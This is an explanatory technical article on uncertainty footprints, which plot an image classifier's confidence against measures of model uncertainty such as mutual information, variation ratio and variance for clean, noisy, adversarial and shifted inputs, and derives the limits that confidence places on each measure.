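# Plotting a classifier's confidence against its model uncertainty across kinds of input

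## Background: class probabilities, model uncertainty and kinds of input

An uncertainty footprint is a scatter plot of an image classifier's confidence and model uncertainty for each input. Confidence, on the horizontal axis, is the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts. Model uncertainty, on the vertical axis, is how much plausible versions of the same classifier disagree about the input. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) coined the name in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*. They drew separate footprints for several sets of images, including ordinary test images, noisy images and adversarial examples (images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong). The idea was that a wrong answer given with high confidence might still be detectable from its high model uncertainty. This idea is contested. Feng, Rudner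 and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Attacking Bayes* on newer models with stronger attacks and found that the detection failed.

### Class probabilities and confidence

The usual test bed is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 pixels by 28. A neural network for MNIST takes the 784 pixel values and computes ten raw scores, or logits, one per digit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

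pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. The ten probabilities add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the confidence. If a classifier has several versions, the confidence is the largest class probability after averaging over the versions.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 5, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.997, even though the image is no clearer. So softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that they match how often the network is right.

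That tie is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(predicted class is correct | confidence = p) = p.

If a classifier is well calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A finite test set can't verify this at every confidence level, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

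Guo and colleagues found that an old five-layer network was close to calibrated on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. They trace this overconfidence to the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower that loss further only by raising its confidence. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, so the network's classifications improved as its probabilities got worse.

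Temperature scaling corrects miscalibrated confidence with little computation by dividing all logits by a single number T before the softmax. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes it as arguably the most common calibration method. The best T is usually above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident. In the example above, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.936 to 0.736 without changing the order of the classes.

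Calibration describes only groups of predictions. Of 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, a perfectly calibrated network gets 20 wrong, but the confidence doesn't show which 20. Calibration also holds only for a particular source of images. Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution, so a value of T that suits clean digits is not guaranteed to suit other images.

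### Where the disagreement comes from

A conventionally trained network has one fixed set of weights, so it produces the same ten probabilities every time the same image is run through it. The spread across repeated runs is therefore zero for both a crisp digit and television static, and carries no information. Training produces only one setting of the weights, but many others would have fitted the training images about as well. On images unlike those, the other settings might have given quite different answers.

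*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches an example with two classes. A single fitted function keeps rising beyond the range of the training data, and the softmax turns its large value at a distant point into a probability of 1 for class 1. Many functions fit the data equally well but diverge beyond it, and passing them all through the softmax gives a wide range of probabilities at the same point.

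A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, rather than a single set of weights. Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of a set of weights proportional to its prior probability times the probability that those weights give to the training labels. A draw is the list of class probabilities that one set of weights sampled from the posterior gives for an input. The network's prediction is the average over draws, and model uncertainty is calculated from their scatter. Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, so every method approximates it. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the standard approximations into sampling and optimisation methods.

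Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a sampling method that treats the current weights as a particle sliding over a landscape whose shape depends on the posterior. It follows the motion for many small steps and records where the particle ends up. Given enough time, its samples come from the true posterior, which is why it is the reference method. However, it requires an extreme amount of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, spread the work over 512 specialised processors and note that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

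Variational inference uses optimisation to find the member of a simple family of distributions that is closest to the posterior. Often, each weight is given an independent normal distribution. The result is easy to sample from, but the number of parameters doubles because each weight has a mean and a variance, and a distribution with one peak is used to approximate a posterior with many.

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on at test time, so that each pass through the network uses a different random subset of units and gives a different draw. They show that this amounts to variational inference for a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model with a distribution over functions. The method is attractive because it works on existing networks without retraining, provided that they were trained with dropout.

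An ensemble is several networks that start from different random weights and train separately, and each member supplies one draw. These draws come from near a few of the posterior's peaks and don't cover the slopes around them. Even so, Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of ensembles came closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than the predictions of standard variational inference did, although neither matched it. A point's vertical position in a footprint therefore depends on the method used to obtain the draws, as well as on the image and the training data.

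### Uncertain data and uncertain models

Suppose a writer leaves the top of a 9 half open, so that half of all readers take it for a 4. A good classifier should give each of the two digits a probability of about 0.5, and so should every draw. More training images would not help, because the image doesn't show which digit the writer meant. Many papers call this uncertainty in the data aleatoric. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, 2024) measure it by asking several people to label the same image and recording how much they disagree.

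Gal and Ghahramani give a good example of model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty. They trained a small network on MNIST and showed it an image of a 1 at twelve successive stages of rotation. It predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five. Around the middle of the sequence, the probabilities from 100 dropout passes could span nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. A person can easily read the rotated digit, but it lies outside the network's training data, so training on rotated digits would presumably resolve the uncertainty.

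Averaging over draws can hide whether the draws agree. With two classes, the average is 0.5 for each class if every draw gives 0.5 to both, but also if half the draws give 0.99 to one class and half give 0.99 to the other. Confidence is the same in both cases, so they can be distinguished only by looking at the individual draws.

In practice, data uncertainty and model uncertainty are harder to separate. A model learns its estimate of data uncertainty, and that estimate can be wrong far from the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the usual estimates of the two uncertainties rose and fell together, with rank correlations of at least 0.78. Some of this correlation comes from the data, since ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training set, but by their estimate that accounts for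 a correlation of at most 0.45.

### Kinds of input

Clean test data are images from the same source as the training images, but the network has not trained on them. They are the baseline, and most predictions on them should be correct, confident and consistent across draws.

Gaussian-perturbed data are clean images with Gaussian noise added independently to each pixel. The standard deviation σ of the noise sets its strength. When pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a σ of 0.5 produces obvious distortions.

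Adversarial examples also alter each pixel, but an attacker chooses the changes. The attacker works within a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which in most of these experiments is the largest amount by which any single pixel may change. A larger ε fools the classifier more often but, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out, makes the changes easier for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used 0.007 on photographs, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and 0.25 on MNIST. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and people can still easily read the altered digits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any image into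 a uniform grey, which no classifier can classify correctly.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

L is the loss for image x with true label y, and its gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that increases it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM's inventors designed it for speed and that it does not look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Mądry and colleagues report that it still cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

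Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to show why such small changes do so much more than random noise. Suppose the model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight of size m and adds up the results. If every pixel moves by ε in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, which is 196m for MNIST (n = 784) at ε = 0.25. Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.25 pushes some terms up and others down, so they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.25·m·√784, or 7m. The attack therefore shifts the sum 28 times as far for about the same amount of change per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

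Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size. It recomputes the gradient at each step and moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε set to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε was 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Their CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to withstand attack, kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so a result against FGSM alone is weak evidence of safety. For a model with draws, either attack has to target the averaged prediction, in practice by averaging the probabilities from many draws before taking the gradient.

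Rawat and colleagues made three kinds of pure synthetic noise. In the first, each pixel is a uniform random number. In the second, each pixel is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance match the MNIST training set. The third also reproduces the correlations between pixels, so blotches appear where digits tend to have ink. None of these images contains a digit, so no answer is correct, and the ideal response is low confidence with high model uncertainty.

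Naturally shifted data are meaningful images of the familiar classes from a different source or under different conditions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses several such collections for ImageNet, including ImageNetV2, a new test set, and ImageNet-R, which holds drawings, sculptures and other renditions. It also uses ImageNet-C, which applies blur, noise and weather effects at several levels of severity. Although these effects are artificial, researchers use them as a stand-in for bad cameras and bad weather.

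Data from unknown classes are clear images of things the classifier has no label for. Feng and colleagues feed photographs of clothing (FashionMNIST) to digit classifiers and street-view house numbers (SVHN) to CIFAR-10 classifiers. The softmax probabilities of the known classes still sum to 1, so a digit classifier must label a shoe as a digit.

### Confident errors

A network can be confident when it is wrong, so the plot needs a second axis besides confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM at ε = 0.25 made a maxout network trained on MNIST misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also gave such a network 10,000 images of Gaussian noise. It assigned more than half of the probability to one digit in 98.35% of cases, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%.

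Rawat and colleagues started from this and concluded that confidence alone is "an incomplete picture of uncertainty". They proposed that a Bayesian network might give the wrong class a high probability on an adversarial example while its draws disagreed enough to flag the input. They did not expect the network to classify such examples correctly. There was some reason to hope the disagreement would appear, because an attack pushes an image away from the training data, where plausible versions of a model should disagree.

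Results published in 2014 also gave a reason for doubt. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and attacked the ensemble as a whole, which produced an error rate of 91.1%. Attacking just one member still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. When a maxout network and a much simpler classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Draws that make the same mistake do not disagree, which leaves open whether a second number computed from the draws can show that something is wrong when the confidence does not.

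## Four measures of model uncertainty and what separates them

The vertical axis of a footprint plots a single number summarizing how the draws for an input differ. Rawat and colleagues computed three measures (predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio), and other researchers use a fourth, the variance of the class probabilities. Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, so it can be high even when every draw agrees. The other three measure disagreement, though they can rank the same inputs differently. Smith and Gal (2018) complain in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that earlier work on detecting adversarial examples mostly overlooked the choice of measure.

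### The formulas

Suppose there are M draws and K classes. Write pₘₖ for the probability that draw m gives to class k, and p̄ₖ for the average of that probability over the draws:

p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ

The confidence is the largest p̄ₖ. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1. It reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally probable, which is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten digit classes. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Many papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits, which makes every value larger by a factor of 1.443, so two plots can be compared directly only if they use the same unit.

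Expected entropy reverses the order of the two steps. It takes the entropy of each draw first and averages afterwards:

E = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), where H(pₘ) = −Σₖ pₘₖ ln pₘₖ

Mutual information is the difference:

I = H(p̄) − E

Mutual information, I, can't be negative, because averaging several sets of probabilities evens them out. The entropy of the average is therefore at least as large as the average entropy, and the two are equal only if all the draws are identical. The name comes from information theory, where I is how much we would learn about the weights from the true label. If all plausible weights give the same probabilities, the label gives no evidence for some over others, and I is 0. Rawat and colleagues call the quantity MUMMI, for "model uncertainty as measured by mutual information". *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026), for instance,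 still uses the split into expected entropy and mutual information.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also give an equivalent formula that makes the disagreement easier to see:

I = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ ln(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ)

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Mutual information is therefore the average divergence of the draws from their mean.

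The variation ratio ignores the probabilities and counts votes. Each draw votes for its top class, and f is the number of votes for the most popular class:

VR = 1 − f/M

The variance measures the squared distance of the draws from their mean, here averaged over the classes as Smith and Gal do:

V = (1/K) Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ (pₘₖ − p̄ₖ)²

### Four inputs worked by hand

As an example, a classifier with two classes receives four inputs. For input A, every draw gives 0.99 to the first class and 0.01 to the second. For B, every draw gives 0.5 to each. For C, half of the draws give 0.99 to the first class and the other half give 0.99 to the second. For D, nine of the ten draws give 0.99 to the first class and one gives 0.99 to the second.

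A draw at 0.99/0.01 has an entropy of −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056 nats, whichever class it favours. The expected entropy of A, C and D is therefore 0.056. For B it is ln 2, or 0.693.

The average class probabilities differ between C and D. For C they are 0.5 and 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 0.693 and the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. For D they are (9 × 0.99 + 0.01)/10 = 0.892 and 0.108, so the predictive entropy is 0.342 and the mutual information is 0.342 − 0.056 = 0.286.

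| Input | Confidence | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variation ratio | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all draws 0.99/0.01 | 0.990 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: all draws 0.5/0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | tied | 0 |
| C: half reversed | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| D: one in ten reversed | 0.892 | 0.342 | 0.056 | 0.286 | 0.1 | 0.086 |

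B and C have the same confidence and also the same predictive entropy, because predictive entropy depends only on the average of the draws. A footprint with predictive entropy on the vertical axis would therefore put B and C at the same point. With mutual information on that axis, B is at the bottom of the plot and C is near the top, because C's value is close to 0.693, the maximum for two classes.

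Input D shows how strongly a single dissenting draw can affect mutual information. Each of the nine agreeing draws diverges from the mean by only 0.079 nats, while the dissenting draw diverges by 2.149. One draw out of ten supplies three quarters of the total. This sensitivity is useful if the dissenting draw reflects a real problem, but it also makes the measure depend on whether the sample happens to include such a draw. Suppose a tenth of the plausible weight settings would reverse the answer. The probability that five independent draws would all agree, and so show no model uncertainty, is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 100 draws, the number Rawat and colleagues used, the probability is below 1 in 30,000.

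Wimmer and colleagues raise this problem for ensembles, which typically have only five to ten members because training each one takes a lot of compute. Small samples also lower the estimate on average. Expected entropy is correct on average at any M, but the entropy of an average over a few draws tends to be too low, which makes mutual information too low by the same amount. With independent draws, the variance formula above gives (M − 1)/M of the true value on average, which is a fifth too low for five members. A point from a five-member ensemble and a point from 100 dropout passes are therefore not quite on the same scale, even if both axes are labelled "mutual information".

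### Counting votes

The variation ratio for B depends on how the software breaks ties. If it always picks the first of two equal classes, every draw predicts the same class and the ratio is 0. If half the draws are instead at 0.51/0.49 and half at 0.49/0.51, the ratio becomes 0.5, the same as for C, although the mutual information is only 0.0002. The ratio can also be too low. If half the draws give the first class 0.55 and half give it 0.99, they all predict that class and the ratio is 0, but the mutual information is 0.167. The variation ratio measures something narrower than the others do, namely how often a randomly chosen version of the model would have classified the input differently. It may be the right measure if only the final label matters.

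A second version of this measure has the same name. It samples a label from each draw's probabilities, instead of taking the draw's top class, and then counts the labels. With many draws, the share of the most frequent label approaches the confidence, so this version approaches 1 minus the confidence, which is 0.5 for both B and C. It measures total uncertainty, and plotting it against confidence would produce a straight line with some sampling noise.

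The largest possible variation ratio follows from the definition. The M votes are divided among K classes, so the most popular class must have at least M/K of them. If it had fewer, all the classes together would have fewer than M. Hence f/M ≥ 1/K and

VR ≤ 1 − 1/K

The votes reach this limit when they divide equally among the K classes, which requires M to be a multiple of K. The maximum is 0.5 for two classes, and 0.9 for ten digits and 100 draws, where each digit gets ten votes. A five-member ensemble can reach only 0.8 on digits, because the top class always has at least one of the five votes.

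Rawat and colleagues print a different expression for the maximum, 1 − |Y|/M², where |Y| is the number of classes. With ten classes and 100 draws this gives 0.999, which can't be right because the most popular class would have only a tenth of a vote. They probably wrote |Y|/M instead of M/|Y| for the number of votes per class. They define the ratio itself correctly, so the error need not affect any plotted value. But it could mislead a reader who uses the printed maximum to judge how high a point is, because a variation ratio of 0.9 on MNIST means that the draws are already as divided as they can be.

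### Variance as a substitute for mutual information

Several early papers on adversarial examples used the variance simply because it was convenient. Smith and Gal wanted to explain why it worked about as well as mutual information, which has a better theoretical basis. They start from mutual information written as a sum over classes:

I = Σₖ [ (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ ln pₘₖ − p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ ]

Then they replace each logarithm with the first term of its Taylor series, ln p ≈ p − 1:

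I ≈ Σₖ [ (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ(pₘₖ − 1) − p̄ₖ(p̄ₖ − 1) ]

The average of pₘₖ over the draws is p̄ₖ, so the linear terms cancel. What remains is

I ≈ Σₖ [ (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ² − p̄ₖ² ]

The bracket is the variance of the probability of class k. The first term of the series is therefore K times V.

The approximation ln p ≈ p − 1 is an expansion around p = 1, so it is accurate only for probabilities close to 1. But the probabilities in a draw add up to 1, so at most one of them can be close to 1, and in a confident prediction the rest are close to 0. At p = 0.01 the logarithm is −4.6, while the approximation gives −0.99. Multiplying by p reduces the error, because small probabilities contribute little to either sum, but the result is still rough. For input C the approximate mutual information is 2 × 0.240 = 0.480, and the true value is 0.637. For D the approximation is 0.173 and the true value is 0.286. The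 approximation never overestimates, because Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, implies that mutual information in nats is never smaller than the summed variances.

If the draws lie close together, it is more accurate to expand around their mean than around 1. This gives

I ≈ ½ Σₖ Vₖ / p̄ₖ

where Vₖ is the variance of class k's probability. Here a class with a small average probability counts for more. The difference can change the order of two inputs. Suppose two draws give the predicted class 0.97 and 0.99. The variance is 0.0001 and the mutual information 0.0027. For another input the two draws give 0.48 and 0.52, so the variance is 0.0004 and the mutual information 0.0008. By variance the second input is the more uncertain of the two, and by mutual information the first one is. So Smith and Gal's argument makes it unsurprising that the two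 measures rise and fall together, but it doesn't make them interchangeable, least of all among confident predictions.

Which order is right? Wimmer and colleagues list several properties that a measure of model uncertainty ought to have. One is that moving all the draws by the same amount, without changing their spread, should leave the measure unchanged. Variance passes this test and mutual information fails it, as the two inputs above suggest. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend variance partly on such grounds. They work class by class, and the variance has an exact split of its own:

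p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ(1 − pₘₖ) + Vₖ

The left side is the total uncertainty about whether the label is k. The first term on the right is the part that remains within the draws, and Vₖ is the disagreement between the draws. This lets a doctor who fears one diagnosis more than the others look at the uncertainty about that diagnosis alone.

The case for the property isn't conclusive, though, because a measure that treats equal steps in probability alike everywhere doesn't reflect how much each step matters. Going from 0.99 to 0.97 triples the stated risk of error, from 1% to 3%, while going from 0.48 to 0.52 would hardly change anyone's decision.

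With more than two classes, the variance can be reported in more than one way. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), a review, mentions both the variance of the predicted class and the average over classes. Suppose a digit classifier's draws split between 4 and 9 as in input C, with zero probability for the other eight digits. The variance for the predicted digit is 0.240, but the average over ten classes is 0.048. The review also warns that the softmax compresses the spread of the logits when one class is far ahead, so clearer data can make the model seem more certain. If the gap between two logits is −1 in one draw and 1 in another, the variance of the probability is 0.053. If the gaps are 3 and 5, they differ by the same amount, but the variance is 0.0004. The review suggests using the variance of the logits instead.

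### Does disagreement mean ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues also have a more basic objection to mutual information. Suppose an input has two possible classes, and the plausible probabilities of the first class are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Many statisticians would call this complete ignorance, and Wimmer and colleagues argue that model uncertainty should be at its maximum here. But the predictive entropy is 0.693 and the expected entropy is 0.5, so the mutual information is only 0.193, less than a third of the value for input C. Much less seems to be unknown about C, where the options have been narrowed to two nearly certain answers.

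Variance has the same problem, since it is 0.083 for the even spread and 0.240 for C. Sale and colleagues keep the requirement on their list but admit that it is controversial in statistics and decision theory. The objection is strongest when mutual information is read as the amount of missing knowledge. If the vertical axis is only meant to show how far the draws disagree, C belongs above the even spread, because its draws disagree as strongly as draws at 0.99 confidence can.

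The complaint about expected entropy is harder to answer. Wimmer and colleagues point out that what researchers read as the uncertainty in the data is an average over the model's current beliefs, which may be wrong. For the even spread, the true data uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 0.693, but the formula returns 0.5 with no sign that this is close to a guess. Expected entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. Since mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, the subtraction doesn't cleanly remove the ambiguity of an image.

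### Images between digits

Smith and Gal used MNIST to test whether the distinction between B and C shows up on actual images. They needed two kinds of image that are hard to classify, one because it resembles a real but ambiguous digit and the other because it resembles nothing in the training set. They made both by interpolation. For the first kind, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, its latent code, and then reconstructs the image from the code. Decoding the point halfway between the codes for a 1 and a 7 produces a single stroke that could be either digit. For the second kind, they averaged the two images pixel by pixel, which produces a faint 1 on top of a faint 7, unlike any digit a person would write.

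They followed one pair of images along both paths. Predictive entropy rose on each path wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly constant on the path through the latent codes but peaked clearly on the path through pixel averages. They then took 3,000 random pairs of test digits from different classes and measured the midpoints. Mutual information was distributed very differently for the two kinds of midpoint, while predictive entropy could not separate them.

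This is good evidence that mutual information can be low on ambiguous digits and high on unfamiliar ones, as the formulas suggest. The experiment depends on the autoencoder's midpoints looking like real handwriting, an assumption Smith and Gal call reasonable but don't check with human readers. It also included no adversarial images. Averaging pixels raises mutual information without any attacker, so a high value marks an image as unusual but doesn't show how it was made.

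### Holes

Smith and Gal also mapped which images a dropout network is uncertain about. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code, so that each code is a point on a plane. They decoded points from across the plane, ran each resulting image through the network, and coloured the point by the network's uncertainty about the image. Near the training digits the map looked sensible, with high predictive entropy and low mutual information on the borders between clusters of digits.

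Further out there were two kinds of failure. In some large regions far from any training digit, predictive entropy was high but mutual information was low, because the draws all gave similarly uncertain predictions. Such an image would land in the same part of a footprint as an ambiguous digit. In other places, which Smith and Gal call "holes", the network was very confident about images that were essentially nonsense. They print one of these, a shapeless smear that the network classified as a 2 with high confidence. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so if predictive entropy is close to 0, mutual information must be too. On a footprint, the smear would lie among the clean digits.

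Smith and Gal's explanation concerns the draws, not the measure. Like other forms of variational inference, dropout tends to settle around one peak of the posterior. This happens partly because the distributions it searches are simple, and partly because the training objective penalises placing probability where the posterior has little far more heavily than it penalises missing regions where the posterior has a lot. The draws are then similar versions of the model, which may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Smith and Gal suspect that attacks on dropout networks succeed by finding inputs where this happens.

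As a remedy, Smith and Gal pooled the draws from a small ensemble of dropout networks, hoping that each network would end up near a different peak. On the new map, some of the holes had filled in, but not all. They compared the maps by eye and did not measure how much area changed. They add that pooling gives a good approximation only if the posterior is concentrated in many peaks of roughly equal weight and training reaches each peak about equally often. Nothing guarantees either condition.

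Some evidence supports blaming the draws. In a second paper from the same year, Smith and Gal (2018) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the computationally demanding reference method, on synthetic images derived from MNIST and built so that they knew each image's exact probability. Model uncertainty correlated with that probability, and adversarial images lay away from the probable ones. Dropout networks again had failures. Researchers can't run the same check on collections of real images, because the probabilities of those images are unknown.

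## How confidence limits the uncertainty a point can show

The confidence at a point limits how high the point can be on a footprint, because both axes are calculated from the same class probabilities. The limits follow from the definitions alone and hold for every classifier and every image. Smith and Gal's network classified the smear as a 2 with high confidence, so the smear had to land low on the footprint, however well or badly the draws represented the posterior.

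### The ceiling on mutual information

The derivation starts from I ≤ H(p̄), the inequality that limited the height of the smear. Mutual information, I, is the predictive entropy, H(p̄), minus the expected entropy, which is never negative, so I cannot exceed H(p̄). Smith and Gal note that an attacker who drives up the probability of one class lowers the predictive entropy, and therefore also lowers the maximum possible mutual information.

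To bring in the confidence c, separate the predicted class from the other K − 1 classes, which share the remaining probability 1 − c. Let qₖ be the fraction of that remainder that goes to class k, so that p̄ₖ = (1 − c)qₖ and the fractions add up to 1. Summing over the other classes,

H(p̄) = −c ln c − Σₖ (1 − c)qₖ ln[(1 − c)qₖ]

The logarithm of the product splits into ln(1 − c) + ln qₖ, which gives

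H(p̄) = h(c) + (1 − c) H(q)

Here h(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c) is the entropy of two classes with probabilities c and 1 − c. The fractions q cover K − 1 classes, so their entropy is at most ln(K − 1). Therefore

I ≤ H(p̄) ≤ h(c) + (1 − c) ln(K − 1)

The first inequality becomes an equality only if the expected entropy is 0, which requires every draw to put all its probability on one class. The second becomes an equality if the other classes share the remaining probability equally. With 100 draws and ten digits, both equalities hold when 91 draws put all their probability on 4 and the other nine each put all of theirs on a different one of the remaining digits. The confidence is then 0.91, and the mutual information is 0.500 nats, which equals the ceiling. A softmax with finite logits never outputs a probability of exactly 0, so real points stay at least slightly below the ceiling.

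The second inequality has the form of Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing. *Quantum information theory* proves Fano's inequality by dividing the uncertainty in the same way, into whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, which other value is true. Fano's inequality uses the actual probability of a wrong guess in place of 1 − c, which in a footprint is only the probability of error that the classifier reports. The ceiling at 99% confidence is therefore the same whether the network is always right or always wrong.

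### Variation ratio and variance

The variation ratio has a similar limit. Suppose a fraction v of the draws do not vote for the class with the highest average probability. Each of these draws gives some other class at least as much probability as this one, so it can give this one at most ½. The remaining draws can give it at most 1. Hence

c ≤ (1 − v) + v/2 = 1 − v/2, so v ≤ 2(1 − c)

The variation ratio is the share of votes that don't go to the most popular class, so it can't exceed v. It is therefore at most 2(1 − c), and also at most 1 − 1/K, as before. At a confidence of 0.9, the share of draws voting against the predicted class can reach 20%, but only if each of those draws splits its probability almost evenly between that class and another, and the remaining draws put all of theirs on the predicted class. Mutual information reaches its ceiling at 0.9 only if every draw puts all its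 probability on one class, which means 10% of the draws vote against the predicted class. On a ten-class problem, no point with a confidence above 0.55 can be at both ceilings, except at a confidence of 1, where both are 0.

For the variance, add up the variances of all the classes:

Σₖ Vₖ = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ² − Σₖ p̄ₖ²

The squared probabilities in a single draw add up to at most 1. The squared averages add up to at least c² + (1 − c)²/(K − 1), their value when the other classes have equal shares. So

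Σₖ Vₖ ≤ 1 − c² − (1 − c)²/(K − 1)

For two classes, the right side simplifies to 2c(1 − c). The ceiling is K times lower in software that averages the variance over the classes, as Smith and Gal do.

The limits for ten classes and any number of draws are:

| Confidence | Mutual information (nats) | Variation ratio | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.078 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
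| 0.95 | 0.308 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.20 | 0.189 |
| 0.7 | 1.270 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1.792 | 0.90 | 0.722 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.90 | 0.900 |

The corner of high confidence and high uncertainty is therefore empty for any network. On an axis that runs up to 2.303 nats, a point at 0.99 confidence can't rise above the bottom 3.4%. An empty corner on a published footprint is no evidence that the network is well behaved, and a cloud of points that slopes down to the right may only reflect this limit.

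Model uncertainty may still help catch confident errors. If clean digits at 0.99 confidence typically have a mutual information of 0.002 nats, a value of 0.05 at the same confidence is unusually high, even though both points appear to lie on the horizontal axis. But the highest possible mutual information falls as confidence rises, and at 0.999 it is only 0.010 nats.

### Predictive entropy on the vertical axis

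With two classes, ln(K − 1) is 0 and the predictive entropy is exactly h(c). Every point then lies on a single curve, which falls from 0.693 at a confidence of 0.5 to 0 at a confidence of 1. For a classifier that separates cats from dogs, plotting predictive entropy against confidence therefore gives no more information than a list of the confidences.

With ten classes, the curve widens into a band whose upper edge is the ceiling in the table. The entropy is lowest when the remaining probability is concentrated on as few classes as possible. At a confidence of 0.5 or more, one other class can hold all of it, so the lower edge is again h(c). The band runs from 0.693 to 1.792 at a confidence of 0.5, from 0.325 to 0.545 at 0.9, and from 0.056 to 0.078 at 0.99. Below 0.5, a single class holding all the remaining probability would be more probable than the predicted class, so at least two classes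 must share it. At 0.4, the lowest entropy is 1.055, which occurs when the average probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Information theorists know both edges from the study of guessing. *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (2014) presents Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the probability of error when the entropy is known, alongside an upper bound due to Feder and Merhav.

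A point's position inside the band shows how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes, but not whether the draws agree. Rawat and colleagues drew one set of footprints with predictive entropy on the vertical axis. In that set, part of the rise in entropy from right to left results from the choice of axes.

### The number of draws

The number of draws sets a second ceiling. Mutual information is the average over draws of Σₖ pₘₖ ln(pₘₖ/p̄ₖ). Since draw m is one of the M draws in the average, p̄ₖ is at least pₘₖ/M. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most M, and

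I ≤ ln M

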